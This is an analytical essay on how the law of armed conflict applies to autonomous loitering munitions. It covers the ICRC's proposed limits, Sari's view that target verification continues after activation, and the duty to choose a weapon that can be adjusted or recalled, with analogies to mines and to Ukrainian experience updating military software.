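A fixed limit is easier to apply than a general standard. The officer who draws the search area can more easily check whether it contains a village than judge whether an expected number of deaths is excessive. The ICRC at first left open whether its limits should be binding law, policy or shared practice (ICRC 2022). Since 2021 it has called for binding rules, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires.

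Boulanin and colleagues trace much of that disagreement to two readings of the law. On one reading, the law governs only effects, so any combination of people and machines is acceptable as long as the results are lawful. On the other, it also requires human judgement, so better technology cannot remove the need for a person. The two groups can agree on limits for a munition that confuses launchers with lorries, but they would probably disagree about limits for a successor that did not.

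Governments have not adopted the ICRC's full list. A December 2025 draft from the UN expert group limited the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, but the group's July 2026 draft dropped that restriction and contained no ban on targeting people. In August, the ICRC asked for both the restriction and the ban, but called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

In November a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the necessary consensus. Experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding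 instrument or were open to negotiating one.

### What militaries could still use

The ICRC argues that its limits resemble what militaries already do, since they mostly use autonomous weapons against military objectives by nature, under supervision and away from civilians. A warship's gun that shoots down missiles on the open sea would probably remain lawful. So would a munition that targets radars in an evacuated area, if it met the limits on time and area and could be switched off or would destroy itself.

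Present practice supports strict limits less strongly than the ICRC suggests. Mines count as simple autonomous weapons under its definition, and it acknowledges that militaries have used them far less carefully, with unacceptable results. Most of the other examples are defensive weapons that wait for a threat. Their record shows that they can operate under tight limits, but it provides little evidence of what an army would give up by accepting the same limits for munitions that search for targets.

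The limit on civilians would also affect some defensive weapons. Certain armoured vehicles carry systems that automatically shoot down incoming rockets. If the limit applied literally, a crew driving through a town would have to switch the system off because civilians and houses are nearby. States would probably insist on an exception, and the crew could hardly intervene in the fraction of a second before a rocket fired from close range hits.

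Where the limits apply, they reduce the need for later adaptation but do not eliminate it. Families can return to an evacuated village sooner than expected, and traffic can leave a blocked road and cross the fields. Jamming or false signals can make a weapon behave differently from how it did in tests. The ICRC itself accepts that difficulties remain even with a predictable weapon aimed only at objects, which is why it wants supervision as well as limits on time and place. An operator with a video link can respond to the returning families, but without the link the families' safety depends on the munition's sensors and on how soon its search ends.

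## The view that part of the duty remains after the weapon is activated

The ICRC asks commanders to finish the legal assessment before they activate the weapon. Sari argues that they can't, because part of the assessment concerns the particular object the weapon will strike, and nobody knows at activation which object that will be. In the lorry case, the staff can decide in advance that launchers of this type are lawful targets, but someone or something has to confirm after take-off that the vehicle by the bridge is a launcher.

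Sari thinks software may carry out the remaining part of the duty if it does so well enough, and he does not conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful. He and the ICRC therefore disagree about when the duty ends and whether a machine may perform any of it.

### The four parts of verification

Article 57(2)(a)(i) reads as if verifying a target were a single act. Sari divides it into four parts:

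1. Gathering information about the object and the situation around it.
2. Judging how reliable that information is.
3. Legal characterization, which means deciding whether such an object is a military objective that the law allows the attacker to strike.
4. Individuation, which means confirming that the object in the weapon's path is the one the attacker assessed.

The treaty expressly mentions only the legal characterization. Sari derives the other parts from the ordinary meaning of "verify", the drafting history and military manuals.

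In a planned NATO air strike, headquarters staff do most of the verification from a description in a folder, which may be weeks old when the aircraft takes off. The crew complete it only when they positively identify the building or vehicle in front of them, the step that failed at Kunduz.

### Why the particular vehicle matters

Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean specific people and objects. A 1958 Red Cross draft of the rule already required attackers both to identify the objective and to check that it belonged to a recognised military category. Norway's military manual requires troops planning to attack a person to locate "the right person". When a UN tribunal tried the Yugoslav commander Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found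 none. They did not consider it enough that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls.

These sources are good evidence that an attacker may not rely on an object's category alone. They are weaker evidence of who must confirm the particular object, because they mostly concern attacks in which people chose the target.

The duty also lasts until the strike. Britain's manual tells staff to keep reviewing target lists as circumstances change, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals say that putting something on an approved list is not enough. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty at activation.

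People who think the commander can comply before launch can answer that the treaty requires only what is feasible. A commander who chose a reliable munition, checked the road and cannot contact the munition after launch has arguably done everything feasible by the time it takes off, so no person has a duty left to perform while the software runs. In that case, Sari's position differs from Schmitt and Thurnher's mostly in wording.

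The two views differ in substance when the munition has a video link. If checking the screen would reveal a mistake, checking it is a feasible precaution that nobody has yet taken. Britain's manual extends responsibility for precautions to anyone with discretion over how the attack is carried out, from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers. An operator who can abort the strike has such discretion, so this reading also helps explain who is still "deciding" after launch.

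The law is less clear about how certain the attacker has to be. According to Sari, Britain treats a possible civilian as a civilian if there is "substantial doubt", Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. In the earlier example with forty lorries, about five matches in six would be launchers, which would pass Norway's test taken alone. Sari thinks the necessary certainty varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. The staff who set the munition's matching score therefore have to make a legal judgement as well as a technical one.

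### How people and machines divide the work

Sari applies the four parts to two models based on real weapons. One is based on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that dives on enemy radars. The other is based on the Israeli company Rafael's SPICE-250, a precision-guided munition that recognises targets by their appearance.

In the second model, Sari imagines a version of the weapon that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown at launch. With the real weapon, a pilot normally chooses the type of target and assigns a particular target to each munition. Rafael has said that users must set their own policy on whether the weapon may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target.

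| Part of the duty | Model based on the Harpy | Model based on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile a library of hostile radar signals, and the weapon detects signals in its area | People prepare the target profiles, and the weapon's camera finds vehicles |
| Judging reliability | People set how close a match must be, and the weapon compares the signals | People set how close a match must be, and the weapon compares learned visual features |
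| Legal characterization | People finish it before launch | People finish it before launch, unless the weapon later changes its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon settles on one radar and dives, and aborts if the radar stops emitting | The weapon ranks the vehicles it finds, tracks one and confirms the match before striking |

The second model relies more on the machine. A hostile radar belongs to the target category because of its signal, so a match nearly confirms the target. A vehicle's appearance is only indirect evidence that the vehicle is military. The munition in the lorry case has the same weakness.

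The second weapon also has to follow its target for a while. If the vehicle drives behind some trees, the software must establish that the vehicle that emerges is the same one. The Harpy strikes as soon as it confirms a match, so it has little need to update an earlier identification.

If the weapon kept learning and changed its own target profiles or matching threshold after people had approved them, it might be making a new legal characterization instead of applying theirs. Sari says this would blur the line between the two. Software that stopped learning before launch would avoid this problem, but people would still need to know which features it had learned to rely on.

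### Incidental harm has to wait too

Sari argues that the rule of proportionality applies only once the weapon has selected a specific target, because nobody can assess the expected harm or the military advantage without knowing what the target is, where it is and what surrounds it. For example, an attacker who has confirmed that a vehicle is a launcher may still not know who is near it.

He says the same of precautions in the choice of means and methods. Their purpose is to avoid or minimise incidental harm, so an attacker who cannot yet assess that harm cannot finish choosing how to reduce it. If the weapon selects among several possible targets, the duty to pick the one that endangers civilians least also remains.

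An assessment before launch still has value. Suppose an army's records show that nobody was near the launcher in 19 strikes out of 20, and that ten people were beside it in the other one. The average is half a person per strike, which a commander might reasonably accept to save a town from rocket fire. But if the munition detects a launcher with ten people beside it, the expected harm from that strike is ten deaths, and the estimate that was sound at launch is badly out of date.

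This supports Sari's claim that the assessment is incomplete at launch. His stronger claim, that proportionality does not yet apply, is harder to accept. The treaty forbids deciding to launch an attack if the harm "may be expected" to be excessive, and a commander can expect harm without knowing which launcher the munition will hit. The United States makes roughly this assessment when it asks whether the risk from activating a weapon is excessive. Sari avoids the worst consequence of his reading because he insists that commanders remain responsible for arranging compliance before they deploy the weapon.

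According to Sari, William Boothby, a British writer on weapons law, suggests that proportionality applies while the system is still determining whether the object is a military objective. Sari objects that verification must come first. That order makes sense legally, but a weapon need not follow it rigidly. If the munition's camera shows a crowd around a possible launcher, the software can abandon the strike without determining whether the vehicle is a launcher.

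### Three ways to comply

In his article for the Lieber Institute, Sari describes three ways to deal with duties that remain after the weapon is activated. They can be combined, but each has a drawback.

The military can have the munition send its pictures to an operator, who checks the vehicle and its surroundings before the strike. This needs a working link and takes time, during which the launcher may fire again or drive away. Sari calls this option "operationally self-defeating", which is too strong for many targets. A launcher parked under trees for half an hour leaves plenty of time for a short look, although an incoming missile does not. There is also a problem of definition, because a munition that had to wait for an operator to approve the particular vehicle would arguably no longer be selecting its target autonomously.

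The software can take over the precautions. Jensen and Sari find nothing in Article 57 that reserves these tasks for people, and Boothby also considers the article neutral on the point. Boothby says the autonomous system must make the necessary determinations when nobody was able to ensure compliance in advance. In an earlier book, however, Boothby thought weapons were unlikely to be capable of this for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians. Sari agrees that present systems cannot make the value judgements that proportionality requires. Relying on software is therefore more realistic for verifying targets than for assessing incidental harm.

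In Sari's view, people must take part even in verification if they can feasibly check the target with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. He would allow a machine to carry out all four parts only if it met the required level of certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. This might happen when human involvement would slow the attack so much that it achieved nothing.

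Sari makes two textual arguments for delegation, and the second is stronger. First, he says that the French version of the treaty, unlike the English, uses a phrase for "those who" plan an attack that is not confined to natural persons. This is weak support, since the drafters in the 1970s were hardly thinking of software. The second argument concerns doubt. The treaty tells attackers to presume that a person, or an object normally used by civilians, is civilian when in doubt, and some lawyers think that only people can doubt. Sari answers that a machine can apply the presumption by holding its fire whenever the target match falls below a set level. The people who set that level must still judge whether it is reasonable.

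The remaining option is to program the weapon to disengage whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects that the strike might harm. No proportionality assessment is then necessary, because the weapon never makes a strike that would need one. This requires less capable software than a proportionality assessment would, but it makes the weapon much less useful. Because the rule must protect property as well as people, a munition over farmland might have to spare every launcher parked near a barn. The software must still distinguish launchers from lorries, since checking for civilians does not verify the target.

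For the munition in the lorry case, the best design seems to be one that holds fire near anything civilian by default and refers the decision to an operator if the link works. The drivers would then have some protection even if the enemy jammed the link, and the operator could still allow a lawful strike near an empty barn. However, the software would have to recognise the lorries and the barn, and nobody could expect it to detect people hidden from its sensors.

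### When the attack begins

Lawyers have asked when an attack begins in order to settle which duties remain after the weapon is activated. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", but does not specify when an attack starts or ends.

The SIPRI report by Boulanin and colleagues describes two ways to decide when an attack begins. The first is to identify the act that triggers the attack, and on this approach they compare activating the weapon with laying a mine. The second is to identify when a person or object comes into direct danger. That could be when the weapon selects it for a strike, when the weapon identifies it as a possible target, or as early as activation, because everything in the search area is then potentially at risk.

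As Sari reports, the legal scholar Diego Mauri draws on Article 49 and the official commentary's treatment of mines to argue that an attack begins when a weapon releases force against a selected target. The ICRC, by contrast, cites the treaty rules on laying mines to support the view that the attack begins at activation. Since each side can find support in the example of mines, it is a poor way to settle the dispute.

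To compare the answers, suppose the munition is already activated when it takes off at 9.15. It begins to search at 9.25, the lorries enter the area at 9.35, and the munition picks out the launcher at 9.40.

| The attack begins when | Time | When the lorries arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The commander activates the munition | 9.15 | Twenty minutes into the attack |
| The munition starts searching | 9.25 | Ten minutes into the attack |
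| The munition selects the launcher | 9.40 | Five minutes before the attack |
| The munition releases force | Seconds later | Just over five minutes before the attack |

If the attack has already begun, the duty to cancel or suspend it clearly applies when the lorries appear. If it has not, the rules for people who plan or decide upon an attack still apply in full at 9.35. The later start helps the drivers only if somebody can still plan or decide, even though it looks more protective. The early start has the advantage of binding the commander before the munition leaves.

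Lawyers also disagree about how much a single attack covers, and Jonathan Kwik, another scholar whom Sari cites, attributes much of the argument over autonomous weapons to this disagreement. On the narrowest view, every firing is a separate attack, which Kwik says would essentially rule out autonomous systems. The ICRC also counts each engagement as a separate attack, but avoids this result by treating every attack as starting when the weapon is activated, so that the commander can assess them together in advance.

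If an operator sends the munition a new target profile at 9.30, while it is in flight, it is unclear whether a new attack begins or the old one continues. According to the SIPRI report, a new attack would presumably require new legal assessments, while resuming a suspended one might not. The distinction is rather artificial here, because an operator who changes what the munition will hit ought to check the new profile either way.

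Sari's central argument does not depend on when the attack begins. Whether it begins at 9.15 or 9.40, the vehicle by the bridge still has to be identified, and nobody could have identified it as the target at take-off. But he does use the earlier starting point to argue against the ICRC.

### Would the ICRC's premises ban every autonomous weapon?

The ICRC says that people must make legal determinations before activation because they cannot delegate them to machines. Sari replies that confirming the particular target is part of a legal determination, and that with an autonomous weapon, this can happen only after activation. If both are right, no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.

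Sari also doubts that anyone can separate technical tasks, which the ICRC would allow machines to do, from the legal determination. A munition that compares a vehicle with a stored profile is gathering information and assessing its reliability, which are both parts of the duty. But a device can gather information that the law requires without making a legal determination, as binoculars do. The munition raises a difficulty because it acts on the match without a person making that determination.

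In the Lieber Institute article, Sari adds that the ICRC contradicts itself. The ICRC says that classifying objects in advance would undermine the duty to keep validating a target, and that attackers must gather information during the attack where feasible. If the attack begins at activation, that information has to be gathered afterwards, and a weapon that selects its own targets would have to gather it itself.

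The ICRC can answer much of this from its position paper. There it warns against classifying objects in advance, but makes an exception, "to some extent", for military objectives by nature, the only targets it would allow. Sari's article omits this exception. The ICRC also expects a person to judge whether the machine's processes are good enough for the particular attack. A commander who has good reason to believe that only enemy launchers can trigger a strike in a stretch of desert has made a legal judgement about all of them, including whichever one the munition finds.

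The ICRC's treaty proposals fit this reply. In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to expand a list of measures for keeping human judgement and control to include the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. Under this approach, people keep control partly by limiting what the weapon can encounter, so that a judgement made in advance remains true.

This is a good answer as long as the limits work, but it fails when something unexpected enters the search area. The commander's judgement, which was meant to cover every possible target, is then wrong, and only an operator or the munition can prevent a mistaken strike. Where the ICRC accepts unsupervised weapons, it has to rely on the weapon to tell a launcher from a lorry, whether or not the ICRC calls that a legal determination.

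Sari's objection therefore refutes the general claim that no part of a legal assessment may be left to a machine, but the ICRC's proposed limits could still be justified because machines do some of these tasks badly. The difference could matter for a future treaty, since the phrase "assessment of legal obligations by a human" in the UN group's June draft could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must perform all of it. Sari considers only the first reading tenable, because the second would make every weapon covered by the text unlawful.

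### What a munition in flight can still change

The claim that the choice of means and methods remains open after activation is too broad when applied to a single munition. In the lorry case, the commander chose the warhead before take-off, and the munition cannot exchange it for a smaller one when the drivers appear, so the choice of means is over. This has little to do with autonomy, since the crew of an aircraft that carries only one type of bomb are in the same position.

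After activation, the remaining choice is mostly one of methods. The munition could wait, shift its aimpoint, dive from another angle or break off the attack. Waiting may be the most useful option. A column of lorries one kilometre long, moving at 40 kilometres an hour, passes a given point in a minute and a half, and a munition with half an hour of flight left can easily wait that long. Shifting the aimpoint on something as small as a launcher helps less, and changing the angle helps only if the software has the locations of the road and the people.

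Calling off the munition can also let the commander continue the wider attack by other means. The force may still be able to send a piloted drone with a smaller missile or wait for ground troops. This depends on someone learning why the munition stopped, so a munition that reports what its sensors detected is more useful than one that destroys itself without sending a report.

Sari's point about verification applies even to a munition with only one warhead and one possible angle of attack, because such a munition still has to confirm that the vehicle below is a launcher.

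The claim about means is strongest for a platform that carries several weapons. Suppose an autonomous drone has two large missiles and two small ones, and finds one launcher in an open field and another beside a farmhouse. Which missile to use on which launcher is a choice of means, and nobody can sensibly make it before the drone finds the launchers. The drone must also decide which launcher to attack first and, after that strike, whether a second strike is still worth the risk.

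If the drone makes these choices alone, its software has to recognise the target and also do much of the work that NATO gives to headquarters staff. Sari's second model is already a step towards this, since it ranks several targets and distributes the attack among them. A group of single-use munitions that share information raises the same issue if their warheads differ, because the group has to choose which munition to send, even though each carries only one warhead.

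## Whether a weapon that cannot be adjusted may be chosen when another can

The commander's choice of munition largely determines how much anyone can change after take-off. Suppose the force in the lorry case has two loitering munitions with the same range and warhead. One sends video to an operator who can call it off, while the other has no data link. The commander launches the one without a link, and the lorries arrive twenty minutes later.

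By then nobody can stop the attack. If feasibility is judged only by the weapon chosen, stopping the attack was not feasible and the commander breached no duty. But stopping it was feasible if the other available weapons also count, because the commander could have launched the munition with the link.

### Judging the choice of weapon

The ICRC (2026) takes the wider view. It says that using an autonomous weapon cannot in itself excuse a failure to take feasible precautions, including those that another weapon would have allowed. For example, a weapon may select and strike targets too quickly for its user to intervene, or its use may make it impossible to warn civilians effectively. If the commander could feasibly have used another weapon that allowed intervention or an effective warning, the rules on precautions "may require" that choice. The other weapon need not be autonomous. The ICRC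 applies the same reasoning to a choice between two autonomous weapons, so the commander here may have to launch the munition with the link.

The treaty's wording supports this view. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires feasible precautions "in the choice of means and methods of attack", and this requirement would achieve little if it applied only after the weapon had been chosen.

The 1996 protocol on mines and booby-traps, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, defines feasible precautions in the usual way and then lists some of the circumstances that matter, including "the availability and feasibility of using alternatives". The list applies only to mines, booby-traps and similar devices, and Article 57 has no such list. But it illustrates the same definition that lawyers already apply to Article 57, so it is also good evidence that "feasible" can include a comparison with other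 weapons.

The rule on means, however, covers only incidental harm. If the danger is that the munition will misidentify a lorry as a launcher, the ICRC has to rely on the separate duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. While planning, the commander can still improve verification by choosing a munition with a video link. The argument therefore probably applies to mistaken strikes too, though less directly.

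Schmitt, who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, writes that an attacker may lawfully use one only to achieve something that other available systems could not achieve with less incidental harm. Read literally, this is stricter than the ICRC's "may require". But a fuller version of his rule also considers the danger to the operator, and he says the rule has "a fair degree of elasticity" because it depends on whether using the competing weapons is feasible. He therefore disagrees with the ICRC mostly about which military reasons justify rejecting the weapon that would cause less incidental harm.

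### Reasons to reject the adjustable weapon

The clearest reason for choosing a weapon that cannot be adjusted is danger to the attacker's own forces. If the only adjustable weapon is a piloted aircraft and the launchers are close to strong air defences, the commander may decline to send it if the risk is too great. A remotely operated munition removes the danger to a pilot, but the enemy may still locate the operator's transmitter and shell it. The law does not specify how much extra danger to an operator justifies a given increase in danger to the drivers.

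Jamming is a weaker reason to choose a weapon that cannot be adjusted than it first appears. A link offers no protection if the enemy is certain to jam it, but a commander usually knows only that it may fail. A munition with an unreliable link is still easier to stop than an otherwise similar one with no link.

The munition's behavior when it loses contact then matters. A 2012 American directive, which Schmitt quotes, prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from engaging targets after losing contact unless an operator had already selected those targets. That rule did not apply to autonomous weapons, but it shows that a military can treat a lost link as a reason to hold fire. But if the munition holds fire whenever it loses contact, the enemy could protect its launchers by jamming the link, and the ability to work through jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting an autonomous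 weapon.

Either the target or the weapon may leave too little time to adapt an attack. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, there may be no time to fetch another munition, and such urgency is ordinarily considered in judging what is feasible. But if the weapon simply acts too quickly for its operator to intervene, the commander could perhaps have chosen a slower one. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has to act that quickly, because a slower weapon would not stop them.

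A shortage of adjustable weapons can also justify choosing one that cannot be adjusted. Schmitt accepts that sending a surveillance drone may not be feasible if the force needs it for a more valuable operation elsewhere, and the same reasoning can apply to munitions. A commander could reasonably save the last three linked munitions for an attack near a town.

This reason is harder to accept if stocks are low because the army preferred to buy cheaper munitions. Article 57(2)(a) binds the people who plan or decide upon an attack, and they cannot choose a weapon that the army never bought. A government could therefore make its commanders' duties less demanding by buying only munitions that nobody can contact.

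The ICRC tries to close this gap through the weapon's design. It derives from the duty to cancel or suspend attacks a requirement that the weapon be supervised or, failing that, have a self-destruct mechanism with a backup. That is a large step, because Article 57 regulates attacks and does not specify what equipment a state must buy. In August 2026, the ICRC asked states to add two provisions to the UN draft, but neither would close the gap, since both concern the choice of targets.

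### Shells and cruise missiles

Armies have long used weapons they cannot recall. An unguided artillery shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away is in the air for about a minute, and nobody can divert it if a lorry appears.

Some cruise missiles leave a much longer gap. The Storm Shadow has a range of 550 kilometres, and according to the UK Defence Journal, nobody can redirect it or alter its target information after launch. At 1,000 kilometres an hour, it would take about half an hour to fly that far. Operators of the American Tomahawk Block IV, which entered service in 2004, can use a satellite link to redirect the missile to any of 15 stored alternative targets or to new coordinates, according to NAVAIR's *Tomahawk*, a page from the US Navy's aviation command.

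Britain has both missiles. If a British commander could use either against a building where a bus might stop, the ICRC's argument would support choosing the adjustable Tomahawk, other things being equal. But the Tomahawk's link would help only if somebody saw the bus and could reach the missile's operators in time.

Shells and cruise missiles show that the law does not prohibit a weapon merely because nobody can recall it. But the rule on means applies to them too, so a commander may not ignore a safer alternative. They are also an imperfect comparison for the loitering munition, because a person chooses where a shell or cruise missile should hit, and staff therefore know where to look for civilians before firing.

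### What states decided about mines

Mines are a closer comparison, since the person who lays one does not know which ship or vehicle will set it off. States have dealt with this loss of control mainly by limiting how long mines remain dangerous and by keeping civilians away from them.

The earliest of these treaties is the 1907 Hague Convention on contact mines at sea, which the US State Department has published in full. The table compares it with the 1996 protocol.

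| Treaty | Weapon | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Unanchored sea mines | They must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control |
| 1907 | Anchored sea mines | They must become harmless if they break loose, and states must do their utmost to limit how long they stay dangerous |
| 1907 | Torpedoes | They must become harmless if they miss |
| 1996 | Anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter | At least nine in ten must destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work after 120 days |
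| 1996 | Other anti-personnel mines | They must meet the same limits, or soldiers must mark, fence and monitor the area and clear the mines before leaving |

The 1907 convention also required that, once anchored mines were no longer being watched, states announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed. A similar warning would be difficult in the lorry case, because telling drivers to avoid the farmland would also alert the launcher crews. Soldiers could perhaps block the road instead, if they controlled it.

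A munition that searches for an hour and then disables itself would meet a time limit like the one for unanchored mines. But the lorries arrive after only twenty minutes, so a limit that suits an unanchored mine may be far too long for a weapon that searches for vehicles.

The convention also obliged states whose mines could not meet its requirements to convert them "as soon as possible". Article 57 contains no such duty to improve an arsenal, which is why the purchasing gap remains.

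The 1907 rules had little direct legal force because they applied only if every state fighting in the war had joined the convention. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, concludes that the rules have never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although they have influenced customary law on sea mines.

Most states came to think that time limits and fences were not enough to protect people from mines on land. In 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, but not mines designed for vehicles. The ICRC points to the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives. The treaty exempts a munition only if it contains fewer than ten of these explosives and each one can detect and engage a single object, destroy itself and deactivate itself.

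These treaties give some support for allowing weapons that nobody can adjust, if those weapons target objects and soon become harmless. They are weaker evidence of what Article 57 already requires, since states wrote special rules for mines partly because the general rules had not protected civilians well enough.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show when the availability of another weapon should change the commander's choice. Suppose the search area is empty at launch, and groups of civilians enter it at random at an average rate of 0.1 an hour, or one every ten hours. The chance that at least one group arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−0.1t), where e is about 2.718. That is 22 per cent for a search of two and a half hours and 2.5 per cent for one of 15 minutes.

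Suppose an operator with a working link stops nine in ten of the strikes that would endanger these civilians. That reduces the risk in the long search from 22 per cent to about 2 per cent. If jamming cuts the link in half of these searches, the average risk is about 12 per cent.

The table shows the chance that civilians arrive and the operator fails to protect them, or that there is no operator who could.

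| Munition | 15-minute search | Search of two and a half hours |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 2.5% | 22% |
| Link that always works | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| Link that fails half the time | 1.4% | 12% |

If the commander may treat the choice of the munition without a link as fixed, only the first row matters. The commander might have to shorten the search but would never have to use the other munition.

If the commander must consider the alternatives, the reason to choose the linked munition is strongest in the long search. A working link removes the danger in about 20 of every 100 searches, and a link that fails half the time still removes it in about 10. The commander would need a serious reason to give up that protection. The possibility of jamming alone would not be enough, but a high risk that the enemy would find and kill the operator might be.

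In the short search, the working link removes the danger in only about 2 of every 100 searches. The ICRC's argument still favours the link if using it has no disadvantage, because the duty is to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. But a moderate danger to the operator could reasonably outweigh such a small gain. The elasticity Schmitt describes therefore matters more in the short search than in the long one.

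If a force has only one linked munition for a long search and a short one, the same figures imply that the link prevents about nine times as much danger in the long search. The shortage therefore justifies using an unlinked munition for the short search, but not for both searches while the linked one stays in storage, unless the commander has a more important use for it soon.

A short search without a link can be safer than a long search with one. A 15-minute search without a link is almost as safe as a long search with a perfect link, and about five times safer than a long search with a link that fails half the time. With these numbers, the short search is safer once the link fails in more than about 1 per cent of long searches.

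A commander who already knows roughly where the launcher is may therefore do better with a short search, even if nobody can adjust the munition. This benefit would largely disappear if the force launched ten short searches in a row without checking the road again.

The calculation also helps to explain why armies accept shells. At the same rate of arrivals, the chance that civilians enter the area is less than 0.2 per cent during a shell's one-minute flight, compared with about 5 per cent during the Storm Shadow's half-hour flight.

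### What the calculation leaves out

The constant rate of arrivals is probably the least realistic assumption. The formula includes only the length of the search, so the commander would have to allow for the size of the area and the state of the fighting when estimating the rate. If fighting drives families onto the roads and the rate rises to one group an hour, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one group will arrive during even a 15-minute search.

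Heavy fighting may also bring more jamming, so the link could fail just when civilians are fleeing. If the link is down four out of five times that civilians arrive, the risk in the long search rises from 12 to 18 per cent, even if the link works half the time overall.

The percentages do not show how likely anyone is to die. The lorries might never come near a launcher, or the munition might strike before they arrive. If the strike is equally likely at any moment in the long search, the chance that civilians have arrived by then is only about half of the 22 per cent. But the calculation excludes civilians whom staff failed to notice before launch.

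It also assumes that both munitions have the same warhead. If the linked munition had a much larger one, it could cause more expected harm despite being easier to stop.

An operator may also stop a lawful strike by mistake, and the launcher may then fire on the town. A commander who rejects the linked munition for this reason would need some evidence of how often operators make that mistake. The comparison between the munitions also depends heavily on how often operators stop strikes that should be stopped and how often the link fails, both of which a force can measure in trials.

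## What can be adjusted in autonomous weapons, and how well it works

The comparison of the two munitions assumed that an operator with a working link stops nine in ten strikes that would endanger civilians. That number was invented, and the history of people supervising automated weapons suggests it may be too high. The munition without a link was also easier to adapt than the comparison implied, because staff could have changed its settings shortly before take-off and engineers could have updated its software some weeks earlier.

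People can adjust some autonomous weapons between activation and strike, but not others. They also make slower adjustments before launch. Those who say that nobody can adapt an autonomous weapon in the field usually mean between activation and strike, which leaves out these earlier adjustments.

### Five kinds of adjustment

| Adjustment | Who or what makes it | How fast | Changes it can handle | What defeats it |
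|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings before launch | The commander and staff | Minutes to hours | Changes they know about or can foresee | Bad information, or nobody thinking to change a setting |
| Software updates between missions | Engineers | Days to weeks | New enemy equipment, seasons, terrain | Too little data, or an enemy who changes faster |
| Intervention in flight | An operator | Seconds to minutes | Anything the operator can see and understand | Jamming, inattention, too much trust in the machine |
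| Preset rules for aborting | The weapon, following people's instructions | Often under a second | Changes that somebody foresaw and the sensors can detect | Hidden people, bad weather, false detections |
| Learning during the mission | The weapon's software | Minutes to hours, in principle | Gradual changes in what the sensors detect | No reliable check on whether it has learned the right thing |

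A munition that breaks off an attack because it detects a civilian lorry is following a preset rule. It learns only if data from the mission changes its software, for example so that it starts classifying a new vehicle shape as a launcher.

All five adjustments change the weapon or what it does. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint SIPRI and ICRC report, also includes controls on the surroundings. For example, soldiers who block the road through the farmland make the attack safer without changing the munition.

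Software that only advises people can adapt too, but it is poor evidence of how well adaptation works in autonomous weapons. For example, Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, trains software to find Russian vehicles in drone footage, but analysts still do most of the classifying. An analyst may notice if the software marks a tractor as a tank, while the same mistake by an autonomous munition could lead directly to a strike.

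### How quickly engineers can update the software

Ukraine's Zvook system, a network of microphones that detects drones and cruise missiles, provides the clearest figure for an update cycle. Its software distinguishes the sound of their engines from the sounds of cars, birds and people. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone. It then trains the software and updates every station remotely. The false positive rate is 1.6 per cent.

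Updating a weapon probably takes longer. A vehicle's appearance varies with the angle, light and weather, so engineers need more examples, and a mistake has worse consequences than a false alarm from a microphone. The hardware can also delay an update. The Ukrainian company ZIR sells a module that lets a strike drone recognise and follow targets. Fitting it to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month because each design needs manual adjustments.

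The enemy adapts over the same weeks. Russia has begun fitting jammers to its Shahed attack drones to protect them from Ukraine's cheap interceptors, and it now flies jet-powered versions at up to 500 or 600 kilometres an hour. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes a Ukrainian interceptor that needed a chemical accelerator to catch the jet-powered drones, a physical change that no software update could have provided.

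Armies also have a stronger incentive to keep up with changes by the enemy than with changes by civilians. An army will notice a new enemy drone when it attacks, but may not notice that farmers have started hanging nets over their lorries to protect them from drones. If the nets make the lorries look more like camouflaged launchers, the munition will make more errors until somebody collects pictures of these lorries and updates it. An army can do this, but it has to give someone the job. Whether the update then needs a new legal review is a separate question.

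### When conditions differ from the training data

The Avengers team learned early how quickly recognition software can go out of date. In 2022 it trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads that Russian columns were using. Then Russian forces retreated from northern Ukraine and the front settled. Few vehicles moved freely past the cameras any more, and the new footage came from drones, with different angles, resolutions and object sizes. The old models became much less useful, even though the targets were still the same kinds of vehicle.

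The team responded by building a large, consistently labelled set of training images and a separate test set that does not overlap with it. For a given tank, the test images include different colours and show it camouflaged, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. Testing software only on images like those it trained on makes it seem more reliable than it is.

The team also found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were much more accurate than a single model for all footage. This suits munitions, which can carry only small computers. But the choice of model presumably becomes another setting that staff can get wrong. A model trained on summer footage from one height may do badly in snow or from another height.

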